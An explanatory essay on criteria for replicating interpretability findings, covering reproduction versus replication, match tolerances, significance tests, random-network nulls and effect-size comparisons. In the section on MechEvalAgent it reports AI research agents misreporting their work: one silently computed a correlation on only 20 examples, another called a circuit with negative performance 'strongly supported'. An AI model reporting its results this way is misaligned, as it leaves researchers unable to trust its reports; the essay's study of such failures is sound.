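# What should count as a successful replication of an interpretability finding

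## What interpretability findings claim and what it means to repeat one

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A language model such as GPT-2 turns a text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every possible next word. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay fixed, while its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes, change with the input. If a₀ is the input and fₙ is the function that layer n applies, then that layer's activations are aₙ = fₙ(aₙ₋₁), and the last layer's activations are the output. Anyone who has the weights can read the activations. Gurnee and colleagues used them in 2024 to catalogue neurons in GPT-2 that activate consistently across contexts.

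A researcher can also overwrite activations and let the rest of the computation run on. *Ablation* removes a component's activation, often by setting it to zero. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, present a system of AI agents that runs such experiments by itself. It zeroed a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in the small open model Pythia-1B, and the model's accuracy at reporting what another person believes fell from 0.86 to 0.34. *Patching* swaps an activation instead of removing it. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version of the same prompt, copies one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measures how far the output moves back. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, define the effect of component k in essentially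 this way:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k's clean activation) − F(corrupted run)

Here F is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the gap between its scores for two candidate words. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this method to locate factual associations in GPT models.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, use a well-known circuit as test material. Given "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", and the proposed circuit for this has 26 attention heads in seven functional classes. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. The Mechanist system, for example, trained one that classifies questions by whether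 they concern a fact or somebody's belief about it. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. Todd and colleagues (2024) found that adding a single vector can make a model perform a task for which the prompt gives no examples.

### Four kinds of claim

The Mechanist study alone contains four kinds of claim, and a later study could confirm one and refute another. The measurement claim is that accuracy was 0.34 on a particular set of prompts with that head set to zero. The decoding claim is that a probe can read the type of question from the activations. The causal claim is that zeroing the head lowers accuracy. The mechanism claim is that the head has a specific role, which Wang and colleagues describe by calling it an attributed-belief head and giving it a place in a "mechanism theory of belief".

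*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much evidence such claims need. It uses three questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Answering one does not settle the next. The paper's example is refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from one layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations makes refusals more frequent, then the activations affect refusal on the tested prompts. The paper argues that this still does not justify calling them *the* refusal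 mechanism, or expecting the result to hold against new jailbreaks (prompts that people write to get around refusals). Similarly, ablating a circuit shows what that ablation does on the tested prompts, but does not show whether the behaviour has a unique location.

Researchers can easily go from a causal effect to a mechanism without noticing. In Pythia-1B, zeroing a different group of heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts (where is the World Cup final, given that James wrongly believes it is in Los Angeles?) from 0.78 to 0.21, and raised accuracy on questions about the other person's belief to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call these personal-belief heads. But a model that had started repeating whichever city the prompt mentioned would get very similar scores. Rerunning the experiment and getting the same scores would confirm the measurement and the causal effect, but it wouldn't show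 which explanation is right. Similarly, Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory mechanisms for one behaviour, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the shape of a well-known figure on rhyme planning without finding the mechanism behind it.

### Reproduction, robustness, replication, generalization

"Repeating" a finding can also mean several things. The Center for Open Science, whose SCORE project assessed claims from the social and behavioural sciences and reported its main results in 2026, classifies repeat studies by what changes from the original. *Reproduction* applies the same analysis to the same data, which in interpretability means rerunning the original code on the same model and prompts. *Robustness* tests apply a different analysis to the same data, for example by replacing a head's activation with its average instead of setting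 it to zero. *Replication* tests the same question on new data, so a study that uses new prompts or retrains the model from a new random start can count as replication. *Generalization* concerns whether the finding extends to conditions that the original claim did not clearly cover, such as another language or model family.

These checks often give different results. In SCORE, about half of the claims reproduced precisely and roughly three-quarters at least approximately. Only about a third of re-analyses landed within a narrow tolerance of the original effect, although most reached the same qualitative conclusion. About half of the claims replicated, with effects typically less than half the original size. The three measures correlated only modestly with one another, so a reproduction, which is the easiest to do, is a poor substitute for a replication.

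Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, from 2025, notes that authors have proposed contradictory definitions. It defines reproducibility as the extent to which a study's results agree with those of its replications, which is nearly the opposite of SCORE's usage. Bai and colleagues score "replication quality" by rerunning the original experiment, which is reproduction in the sense above.

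Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. A consistent result must raise confidence in the claim, and an inconsistent one must lower it. They reject the usual definition, repeating a procedure and seeing whether the finding recurs, as "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Nobody repeats a procedure exactly, and the usual definition gives no rule for which changes are minor. For example, it doesn't settle whether a team repeating an American behavioural experiment with Tagalog speakers in the Philippines must keep the materials in English. Under Nosek and Errington's definition, calling a study a replication is a theoretical commitment, because whoever does so accepts, before seeing the data, that the claim covers the study's conditions and that a failure would count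 against it.

The two halves of that condition are more tightly linked than they look. Let C be the claim and S a successful outcome. Then

P(C) = P(C | S) · P(S) + P(C | not S) · P(not S)

so present confidence is an average of the confidence one would have after a success and after a failure. If success would raise it, failure must lower it. The amounts can differ a great deal, though, and Nosek and Errington do not require them to be equal. Suppose researchers have found a circuit in GPT-2 small, and the claim, at even odds, is that language models in general use it. Suppose also that a search in a second model would find the circuit with probability 0.3 if the claim is true, since search methods miss things, and with probability 0.05 if it is false. Finding the circuit then lifts confidence from 50% to 86%. Not finding it lowers confidence only to 42%. Many researchers would announce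 the success and shrug at the failure, and Nosek and Errington would call what they are doing a generalizability test. To turn it into a replication one needs a search that would very probably succeed if the claim were true.

Their account has a drawback, which they admit. Whether a study counts as a replication depends on what people expect, so people will disagree about it, and once the results are in they can reclassify an unwelcome failure as "not really a replication". Sometimes they will be right. Otto Loewi showed with frog hearts that nerves signal chemically, but later attempts to repeat his experiment failed until physiologists realised that he had used winter frogs, whose hearts respond much more visibly than those of summer frogs. The experimenters who failed had been studying something else. Using a model of a different size or family may also change what is being studied, and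 interpretability has little theory for predicting when it will. Joshi and colleagues complain that the target of an interpretability claim often stays implicit, so the second team has to write down what the first team was committed to.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) first reproduces basic results from the AI company Anthropic on features, which are patterns in a model's activations that people can interpret. It then separately examines whether the results hold across features, contexts and steering settings. Its working assumption for this second part is that even a few easily found shortcomings are cause for concern if the method is to be used in safety-critical settings. This makes clear that the claim being tested is usefulness for safety, not the existence of some interpretable features, and it lets failures count against that claim, though some may find the standard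 too strict.

### Why a cheap reproduction still fails

Reproduction should be easy in interpretability research. A researcher who works on an open model can download the same model that the original study used. Its weights do not change, and the same prompt gives the same activations apart from small rounding differences between machines and software versions. In the social sciences, by contrast, the data are often missing. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers and found that data had been made available for only 144.

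Coding agents are also reducing the labour that replication takes. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five evaluators try to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers, over 50 sessions with and without a coding agent. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long as those with it. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything after the initial setup on its own.

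Bai and colleagues tested interpretability research with MechEvalAgent, a system that runs on the coding agent Claude Code and evaluates a research output by executing its code. They gave it 30 outputs: ten in which AI agents tried to redo published findings, ten in which AI agents investigated open questions, and ten code repositories by human researchers. For the reproduction step, a fresh session of the agent gets the plan and the code but not the report, so that it cannot copy the reported conclusions, and a separate agent then compares the results. The system fills in a pass-or-fail checklist on coherence, reproducibility and generalizability three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

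Human experts who filled in the same checklists agreed with the system on 86% of items for the redone findings and on about 81% for each of the other two groups. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures that the humans found, and 51 more that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from executing code, or showed it only the report, agreement dropped to about 45% on average. The comparison with humans is limited, since the three experts also wrote the paper and only one of them judged each output. Still, the drop to 45% is large, and it supports the paper's main claim that reading a report is a bad way to find out whether its numbers can be reproduced.

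More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check. The checks cover whether each block of code runs without error and whether any block duplicates another. Bai and colleagues note that AI agents often hit an error early and fixed it a few blocks later, and humans agreed with the system on duplication only 30–40% of the time. The 90% therefore doesn't estimate how many findings would disappear on a rerun. Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages or arrays whose shapes did not match what the code expected of the model's internals. Others were more serious. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for the probe analysis and adversarial tests that its paper reports. Another contained a notebook file that would not open.

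In one of the AI-generated outputs, an agent redoing the John-and-Mary circuit concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Rerunning the work would not have exposed the problem, because a perfect reproduction would return −4.2% again.

### How close is a match?

One case in the study involves a circuit for completing acronyms, such as CEO from "Chief Executive Officer". An AI agent had redone a published finding and reported a correlation of 0.66 as its measure of how well the circuit performed. When MechEvalAgent reran the work, the circuits overlapped but the correlation was 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. It was caused by a single line of code with which the first agent had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The agent hadn't reported this, and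 MechEvalAgent used the full dataset, as the written instructions specified.

Bai and colleagues allow a replicated value to deviate from the original by up to 5%. The replication got 0.72 where the original was 0.66, a difference of 9%, so the item failed. Other projects use different thresholds.

| Project | Rule for a match | 0.72 against 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Nadgir and colleagues | Equal after rounding; if not, within a 95% prediction interval from repeated runs | No match, if every run gives 0.72 |
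| Bai and colleagues | Within 5% of the original | No match |
| Miske and colleagues | Within 15% of the original effect, for an approximate match | Approximate match |

The first rule comes from the 20-paper study, which grew out of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which AI agents have to regenerate a paper's results from its code and data. Evaluators first rounded their result to as many decimals as the paper gives and checked for near-exact equality. If that failed, they were to run the code twice more and compute an interval of

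mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, s their standard deviation and t the appropriate value from Student's distribution. For three runs this comes to about five standard deviations either side of the mean, which is generous. The instructions speak of whether the *reproduced* value falls inside, but a value that helped to set such an interval always will. The test has force only if the published value is the one that must fall inside.

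Eighteen of the 20 targets were matched. Attempts at one of the others gave a number that did not match, and attempts at the other gave nothing usable. A target counted as matched if any of its two or three attempts succeeded, and the machine-learning papers were all award winners, so 18 out of 20 probably overstates how often results in the wider literature would match. The targets also differ in what a match could mean. One is the number of dialogues in a training set, 8,438, where being off by one is an error. Another is the prediction error of a forecasting model, which can change with the random start of training. A third is only the direction of a difference, whether one group is more conservative than another.

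An interval that widens with the noise between runs suits the forecasting model. It doesn't work for a computation on fixed weights, because repeated runs give the same result and the interval shrinks to a point. Fixed percentages have a different problem, which is that whether a result falls within them depends on how it is expressed. A drop in accuracy from 0.97 to 0.93 is within 5%, but the same change more than doubles the error rate, from 3% to 7%.

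For interpretability, the rule should probably be strict where the computation is deterministic. If the weights, prompts and code are the same, a difference in the second decimal has a cause that somebody can find, as with the 20 examples, and finding it is more useful than a verdict of pass or fail. Where chance enters (training a probe, sampling text, drawing a random subset of prompts), several runs should set the tolerance, though even several runs can miss variation. While building CORE-Bench, researchers ran one paper's code three times and got the same answer each time. After several agents had "failed" the task, they ran it twice more and found that the answer varied. Another answer changed between Python 3.6 with old libraries and Python 3.12 with newer ones.

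A failed match also provides little evidence about the claim itself. If the acronym correlation is computed across examples, a value of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, and 0.72 is well inside it. The rerun rightly counts as a failed reproduction because the report did not describe what the code did, but the two values are nearly equivalent as evidence about the circuit.

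Two venues invited work of this kind in 2026. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a reproducibility challenge on stronger baselines, ablations of a method's own parts, generalizability, and better evaluation. Its organisers want to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity, and they welcome negative results as evidence about the conditions under which claims hold. By Nosek and Errington's test, this mostly describes generalizability studies. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, added a new track. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce, and the journal TMLR handles the reviewing. Neither call gives a criterion for telling a partial replication from a failure. A call for papers doesn't need one, since a criterion that suits a correlation on fixed weights will not suit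 a claim about an attention head's function.

Psychology and related fields have no agreed criterion that interpretability could adopt, either. FORRT, a group that publishes guidance on replication research, sees no strong consensus on what counts as success and reprints a table of about fifty measures. Most are meant for cases where the same analysis is run on new data. The measure that requires the least calculation checks only whether both studies found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

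## Matching statistical significance, and what the result is tested against

Under the significance criterion, a replication succeeds if its effect is in the same direction as the original and is statistically significant, which usually means a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. With large samples, the test is whether z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample), is more than 1.96 from zero in the original's direction.

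Suppose a steering study finds that adding a vector to a model's activations shifts its behaviour by 20 points, with a standard error of 4. A replication finds a shift of 12 points, with a standard error of 3. The z-scores are 20/4 = 5 and 12/3 = 4, so both shifts are statistically significant. They are also in the same direction, so the replication succeeds by this criterion, which doesn't consider the fall from 20 points to 12.

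The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), applied this criterion to repeats of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported positive results. If all 97 effects had been real and the original estimates accurate, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 35 were.

Researchers still rely on the criterion. Nearly two-thirds of the replication projects covered in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* used at least one measure based on significance. For the SCORE project, Tyner and colleagues (2026) used the criterion to conclude in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that about half of the claims replicated (151 of 274). They also tried a dozen other measures, which gave widely varying success rates, but significance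 was the only one they could apply to every claim. Analysts' own judgments of whether a study had replicated correlated with significance at 0.98, so people seem to use the criterion even when they aren't told to.

### A sharp line through noisy results

Two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives the example of an original study with p = 0.049 and a second study with p = 0.051, which would count as a failed replication. If the second study had reached p = 0.03, it would have counted as a success, although its result could have been further from the original. The report calls it "restrictive and unreliable" to accept a replication only when both studies are significant.

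A result may also be non-significant only because it is imprecise. If the second steering team had used a fifth as many prompts, its standard error would have been about 6.7, and the same 12-point shift would have given z = 1.8, which would have counted as a failed replication. Amrhein and colleagues point out in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)* that two studies with exactly the same estimate can differ in significance because one is more precise. Chance alone also produces many disagreements. If two studies each have an 80% probability of detecting a real effect, only one of them will be significant in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases.

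The Open Science Collaboration found that the non-significant p-values were spread widely instead of clustering just above 0.05, which counts against near misses as the main explanation for psychology's poor record. But its figure of 89 expected successes relied on the original effect sizes, which averaged a correlation of 0.40, while the replications averaged 0.20. A study with the median replication's sample of roughly 70 has only about a 37% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20. Some of the failed replications were therefore probably testing real effects that were smaller than the original studies had suggested.

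A sharp significance threshold has some value, since people often have to decide whether to build on a finding. FORRT describes this as a trade-off between dividing a continuum in two and reaching a clear decision. The more serious problem for interpretability arises when a study has so much data that almost any result passes the threshold.

### When prompts cost almost nothing

Suppose a researcher measures a model's behaviour on n prompts with steering and on n other prompts without it. If the true difference is d standard deviations, then z will be around

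z = d × √(n/2)

With 10,000 prompts in each condition, an effect of d = 0.03 gives z = 2.1, which is significant. An effect of that size is close to nothing. If one picked a steered and an unsteered output at random, the steered one would score higher about 51% of the time. By contrast, a psychologist with 35 people in each group needs an observed difference of nearly half a standard deviation to reach significance. Psychologists worried about having too little statistical power, but an interpretability researcher can generate another 10,000 prompts in an afternoon and will often have too much. (Whether prompts are the right thing to count is a separate question.)

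Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2022), in *The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size*, show what this does to replication. If the original study had a z-value of z₀, and the replication has c times its sample size, then the replication is significant whenever

replication effect / original effect ≥ 1.96 / (z₀ × √c)

The right-hand side approaches zero as c grows, so a large enough replication will confirm the original result with any positive effect, however small. In the steering example, the replication needed a shift of only 5.9 points, 29% of the original shift. With a hundred times as many prompts, it would have needed 0.6 points.

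Held and colleagues find it contrary to common sense to call such a result a success, and they propose a stricter test. It starts from a sceptic whose prior belief in a near-zero effect is just strong enough to make the original unconvincing, and it requires the replication to conflict with that belief. This sets a minimum size for the replication effect, however much new data is collected. For the steering example, their formula gives a minimum of about 2 points. But the minimum depends on the original's z-value. If the original had also used a hundred times as many prompts and still found 20 points, its z would have been 50 and the minimum about 0.02 points. So the test works when the original study was modest in size, but in interpretability the original team can easily run many prompts too.

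In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) considered a case where the true correlation was 0.3 in the original study and 0.1 in the replication. They calculated that the replication's chance of passing depended mostly on its sample size. By the usual power formula, the chance is about 31% with 215 participants and over 99% with 2,231. They count a pass here as correct, despite the smaller effect, because both studies support the conclusion that a positive effect exists. That is reasonable if the original claim was only that there is an effect in that direction.

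For interventions on a network, however, showing that an effect exists tells us little. Adding almost any vector to the activations, or zeroing almost any component, changes the outputs at least slightly. The hypothesis of exactly no effect is therefore false before anyone runs the experiment, and a test with enough prompts will reject it. Only the direction of the effect is in doubt. If a vector changes a second model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the original claim, the change will be in the predicted direction about half the time. The probability of a false success is then close to 50%, when the test was supposed to keep it at 2.5%.

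### The dead salmon and the random network

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether the signal in each small cube of the scan (a voxel) differed between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, they found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 should pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds.

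Their argument was about correcting for multiple tests, which researchers who search through thousands of neurons also have to do. The salmon was also useful because everyone knew it could not do the task, so whatever the analysis found had to be an artefact. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recommend an equivalent for neural networks, a network without the claimed mechanism that researchers analyse by the same method for comparison. They call this a *computational null*, and the simplest one has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights.

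They demonstrate the problem on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and checked whether its activations correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. As with the salmon, we would not expect these to survive a correction for multiple tests. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, but for a different reason. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can pick up on words like "awful" even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

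To deal with this, Méloux and colleagues replace the comparison with chance by a comparison with B random networks. They apply the same method to each of them and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so even a small number can be enough. They ran the test with 100 random networks on three probing tasks:

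| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer is far better than guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and the effects are much smaller |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160m | Even the input layer is far better than guessing | The final layers are significantly better |

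For the third task they randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents its input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. So the model builds up some spatial information as it computes, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

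The test rules out the claim that training the layers produced the result, but it doesn't show that the information is absent. Parts of speech, for example, can largely be read from the words themselves, and they remain readable after the words pass through random layers. The researcher learns how much the trained computation adds.

This matters for replication because a repeat study uses the same comparison as the original. If a second team probed BERT for sentiment on new reviews and compared the result with guessing, it would almost certainly find a significant effect in the same direction, but it would very likely find one with an untrained BERT too.

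### Errors that replicate

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong. *Estimation error* covers variation between datasets, random seeds and settings, and failure to correct for multiple tests. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a *mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim*, as when researchers show that a concept can be decoded from a network and conclude that the network computes it.

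Of these problems, repeating a study and checking for significance mainly exposes estimation error, because a chance result in one dataset is unlikely to recur in another. Even this requires the second team to test the same component as the first. If the team may search again, it will probably find a spurious effect somewhere, just as a scan of a second dead salmon would probably show active voxels. The other three problems stay the same from one sample of prompts to the next, so a finding that suffers from them can replicate perfectly. Computational nulls help with many mismatches between measurement and claim, but non-identifiability remains, and Méloux and colleagues consider it the deeper issue.

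They illustrate it with a tiny network. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, and so does one containing only B. One team could report A as the mechanism, a second could confirm on fresh inputs that A suffices, and both would miss that B does the same job. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, but a different intervention can. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the input, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Here the researcher knows which intervention to try, but finding it in a large network is an open problem.

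### Is a random network too easy to beat?

Unlike a random network, a trained model has learned which words are common, which ones go together and how sentences are built. Any of this could raise its score without the specific mechanism the researcher proposes. Scoring higher than a random network therefore shows only that training made some difference. Méloux and colleagues concede this, calling the correction of dead-salmon artefacts "a low bar".

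They list several nulls that keep more of the trained model. A researcher can randomise the weights in just one block of layers, which tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Another option is an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. If the checkpoint has learned grammar but doesn't yet show the behaviour in question, and the method still finds the claimed mechanism in it, then the method is probably picking up something more general. A randomised block feeds later layers activations that did not occur in training, and an early checkpoint may already contain part of the mechanism. Still, both nulls are much harder to beat than a fully random network, and replacing one block takes little compute.

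*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) goes further, leaving the language model fully trained and restricting the training of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for a concept. The paper tests autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, and others whose directions were kept close to their random starting points. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for reading out concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

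One of the three restricted versions is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, so each could gain a learned part up to three-quarters as long as the random part. Even so, the result makes a score of 0.90 much less impressive, and a second team that got 0.90 again would have learned little about whether the dictionary was meaningful. A demanding null also does not solve the problem of excessive power, because with enough test items the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 would be statistically significant. Researchers would still have to decide whether a difference of 0.03 matters.

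In the steering example, a suitable null could change the verdict. Researchers often make a steering vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. Suppose each team also shuffles the prompts between the two sets 100 times, each time computing a meaningless vector of the same length and measuring the shift it causes. If none of the original team's meaningless vectors shifts behaviour by 20 points or more, then p = 1/101, about 0.01. If eight of the second team's shift it by 12 points or more, then p = 9/101, about 0.09, and the replication fails, even though the second team's original result was distinguishable from zero (z = 4).

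### Where the criterion still works

The National Academies advise researchers to first specify which attribute of a result they want to replicate, such as its direction or its size. Matching significance suits claims about direction, if the original study predicts one. A replication can contradict that prediction, as in SCORE, where 24 of the 274 claims came out significant in the opposite pattern. Similarly, an interpretability claim that a head suppresses a behaviour is wrong if removing the head makes the behaviour rarer.

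The criterion also works better when there are few independent observations. If a team trains eight models from different random starts and measures one effect in each, the average has to be at least 0.84 standard deviations from zero to be significant, so any effect that passes is fairly large relative to the variation between models. A failure is only weak evidence against the effect, though, because a test on eight models could easily miss a moderate one.

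Drug approval nearly meets all of these conditions. The US regulator's standard, which Held and colleagues use as their benchmark, is "at least two adequate and well-controlled studies, each convincing on its own". In practice, this usually means two significant results in the same direction. Enrolling patients is expensive, which limits sample size, and everyone knows in advance which direction counts as improvement. The usual comparison is with a placebo, which matches the treatment in everything except the drug. Researchers could do something similar in a steering study by predicting the direction of the shift, testing it in eight separately trained models, and comparing each result with vectors made from shuffled prompts. This would take far more work than running another 10,000 prompts through one model, but it would make a second significant result informative.

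## Comparing effect sizes between the original and the replication

A significance test takes no account of the fall from 20 points to 12 in the steering example. To judge that fall, researchers have to compare the two estimates directly. Let E₁ and SE₁ be the original estimate and its standard error, and E₂ and SE₂ the replication's. Three common checks set a limit on the gap between E₁ and E₂:

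| Check | Largest gap that counts as success |
|---|---|
| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 1.96 × SE₂ |
| Replication estimate inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 1.96 × SE₁ |
| Replication estimate inside the 95% prediction interval | 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²) |

Unlike a confidence interval, which gives a range for the true effect, a prediction interval gives a range for the next study's estimate, so it has to allow for the sampling error of both studies. Patil, Peng and Leek applied prediction intervals to psychology in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016). A fourth comparison is the ratio E₂/E₁, which has no built-in limit.

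Here is how the steering example comes out, first with the original standard errors and then with both divided by ten, which would take about 100 times as many prompts:

| Comparison | Standard errors 4 and 3 | Standard errors 0.4 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Is 20 inside the replication's confidence interval? | No (6.1 to 17.9) | No (11.4 to 12.6) |
| Is 12 inside the original's confidence interval? | No (12.2 to 27.8) | No (19.2 to 20.8) |
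| Is 12 inside the prediction interval? | Yes (10.2 to 29.8) | No (19.0 to 21.0) |
| Ratio, with its own 95% interval | 0.6 (0.29 to 1.13) | 0.6 (0.56 to 0.64) |

The prediction interval turns a success into a failure although neither estimate has moved.

### Confidence intervals are the wrong yardstick

The two confidence-interval checks fail too often because each accounts for the sampling error of only one study. In *Prediction Interval*, Spence and Stanley (2016) simulated pairs of studies that sampled the same population. With equal sample sizes, the original's 95% confidence interval contained the replication's result only 83–84% of the time. With 50 people in the original and 100 in the replication, the confidence interval contained the result 89.7% of the time and the prediction interval 95.2%.

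Checking whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's interval is worse, because it treats the original as exact. Stahel (2025) points out in *Replicability* that a large enough replication will almost certainly fail this check, however good the original study was. If both studies measure the same effect, the check fails 38% of the time when the replication has four times the sample, and about 85% of the time when it has 100 times the sample. Some people instead check whether the two intervals overlap at all, which is much too lenient because two equally large studies of the same effect will have overlapping intervals more than 99% of the time.

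Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, applied all three checks to the same 97 effects and got a different rate of agreement from each. The original estimate was inside the replication's confidence interval for 18% of the effects, and the replication estimate was inside the original's for 43%. They attributed this difference to the original experiments' smaller samples, which gave wider intervals. The replication estimate was inside the prediction interval for 58%.

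### Too lenient with little data, too strict with a lot

If both studies measure the same effect, the prediction interval is the only one of the three checks that replications fail 5% of the time, as they should. But the less precise the original study is, the easier this check is to pass. If the first steering team's standard error had been 10, its 20-point shift would still have been barely significant, but the prediction interval would have run from −0.5 to 40.5, and a replication that found no shift would have passed.

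This complicates Patil, Peng and Leek's encouraging result for psychology. They reported that 77% of the replication effects were within the prediction interval, although only 36% of the studies had replicated by statistical significance. They acknowledge that some of those successes are weak evidence that an effect exists, because almost any replication result would fall within the interval when the original estimate is imprecise. In *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science*, Leek (2015) gives the share inside the interval as 72%, and reaches 77% by adding replications that came out above it. He considers this "not bad", although one would expect 95% if the studies differed only by sampling error.

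Interpretability researchers will more often have the opposite problem. With 100 times as many prompts, a replication that found a shift of 18.9 points would fail. Stahel argues that two studies never have exactly the same true effect, so testing for a difference of zero is as unhelpful as testing for an effect of zero. So with enough prompts, nearly every replication will fail the prediction interval test, including those that pass the significance criterion.

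One can widen the interval to allow for real differences between studies. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, let the true effect vary with standard deviation τ, which gives

E₁ ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + 2τ²)

With τ = 3 points, the interval for the precise pair of steering studies runs from 11.6 to 28.4, and the replication passes again. But we can't estimate τ from a single pair of studies. *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies* (2022) suggests taking it from expert judgment, from earlier replication projects, or from the largest variation one would tolerate. For a replication in a new model, τ would have to include the variation between models, which researchers would need to measure.

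The interval is also centred on the original estimate, which may be inflated. A team that tries a steering vector at 30 layers and reports the best result will usually overestimate the shift. Pawel and Held multiply the original estimate by 1 − 1/z² when they assume no variation between studies. This reduces a result with z = 2 by 25%, but reduces the steering result, with z = 5, by only 4%. The correction depends only on z, so it doesn't account for how many layers the team tried.

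The ratio avoids most of this. More data narrows its interval but doesn't push the estimate towards success or failure. If researchers calculate the interval by Fieller's method, which allows for error in both studies, it contains 1 exactly when the simple prediction-interval check succeeds. The interval therefore gives the result of that check and also shows how large the replication effect could be relative to the original. In the first column of the steering table, the replication effect could be anywhere from a third of the original to slightly more than all of it. In the second, it is about 40% smaller than the original, and people can argue about whether that matters.

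### The sceptical p-value and the replication Bayes factor

Two other methods combine the size of the replication effect with the evidence that it exists. One is the test by Held and colleagues that starts from a sceptic who believes the effect is near zero. Its result is a *sceptical p-value*. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two studies' z-values, and c = SE₁²/SE₂², which is usually the replication's sample size relative to the original's. One solves

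(z₁²/z² − 1) × (z₂²/z² − 1) = c

for z and converts it to a one-sided p-value. If the two studies' own p-values stay the same, the sceptical p-value rises as the replication effect shrinks relative to the original. Held and colleagues recommend 0.062 as the threshold for success. They chose it so that if the original was only just significant, the replication has to find a larger effect.

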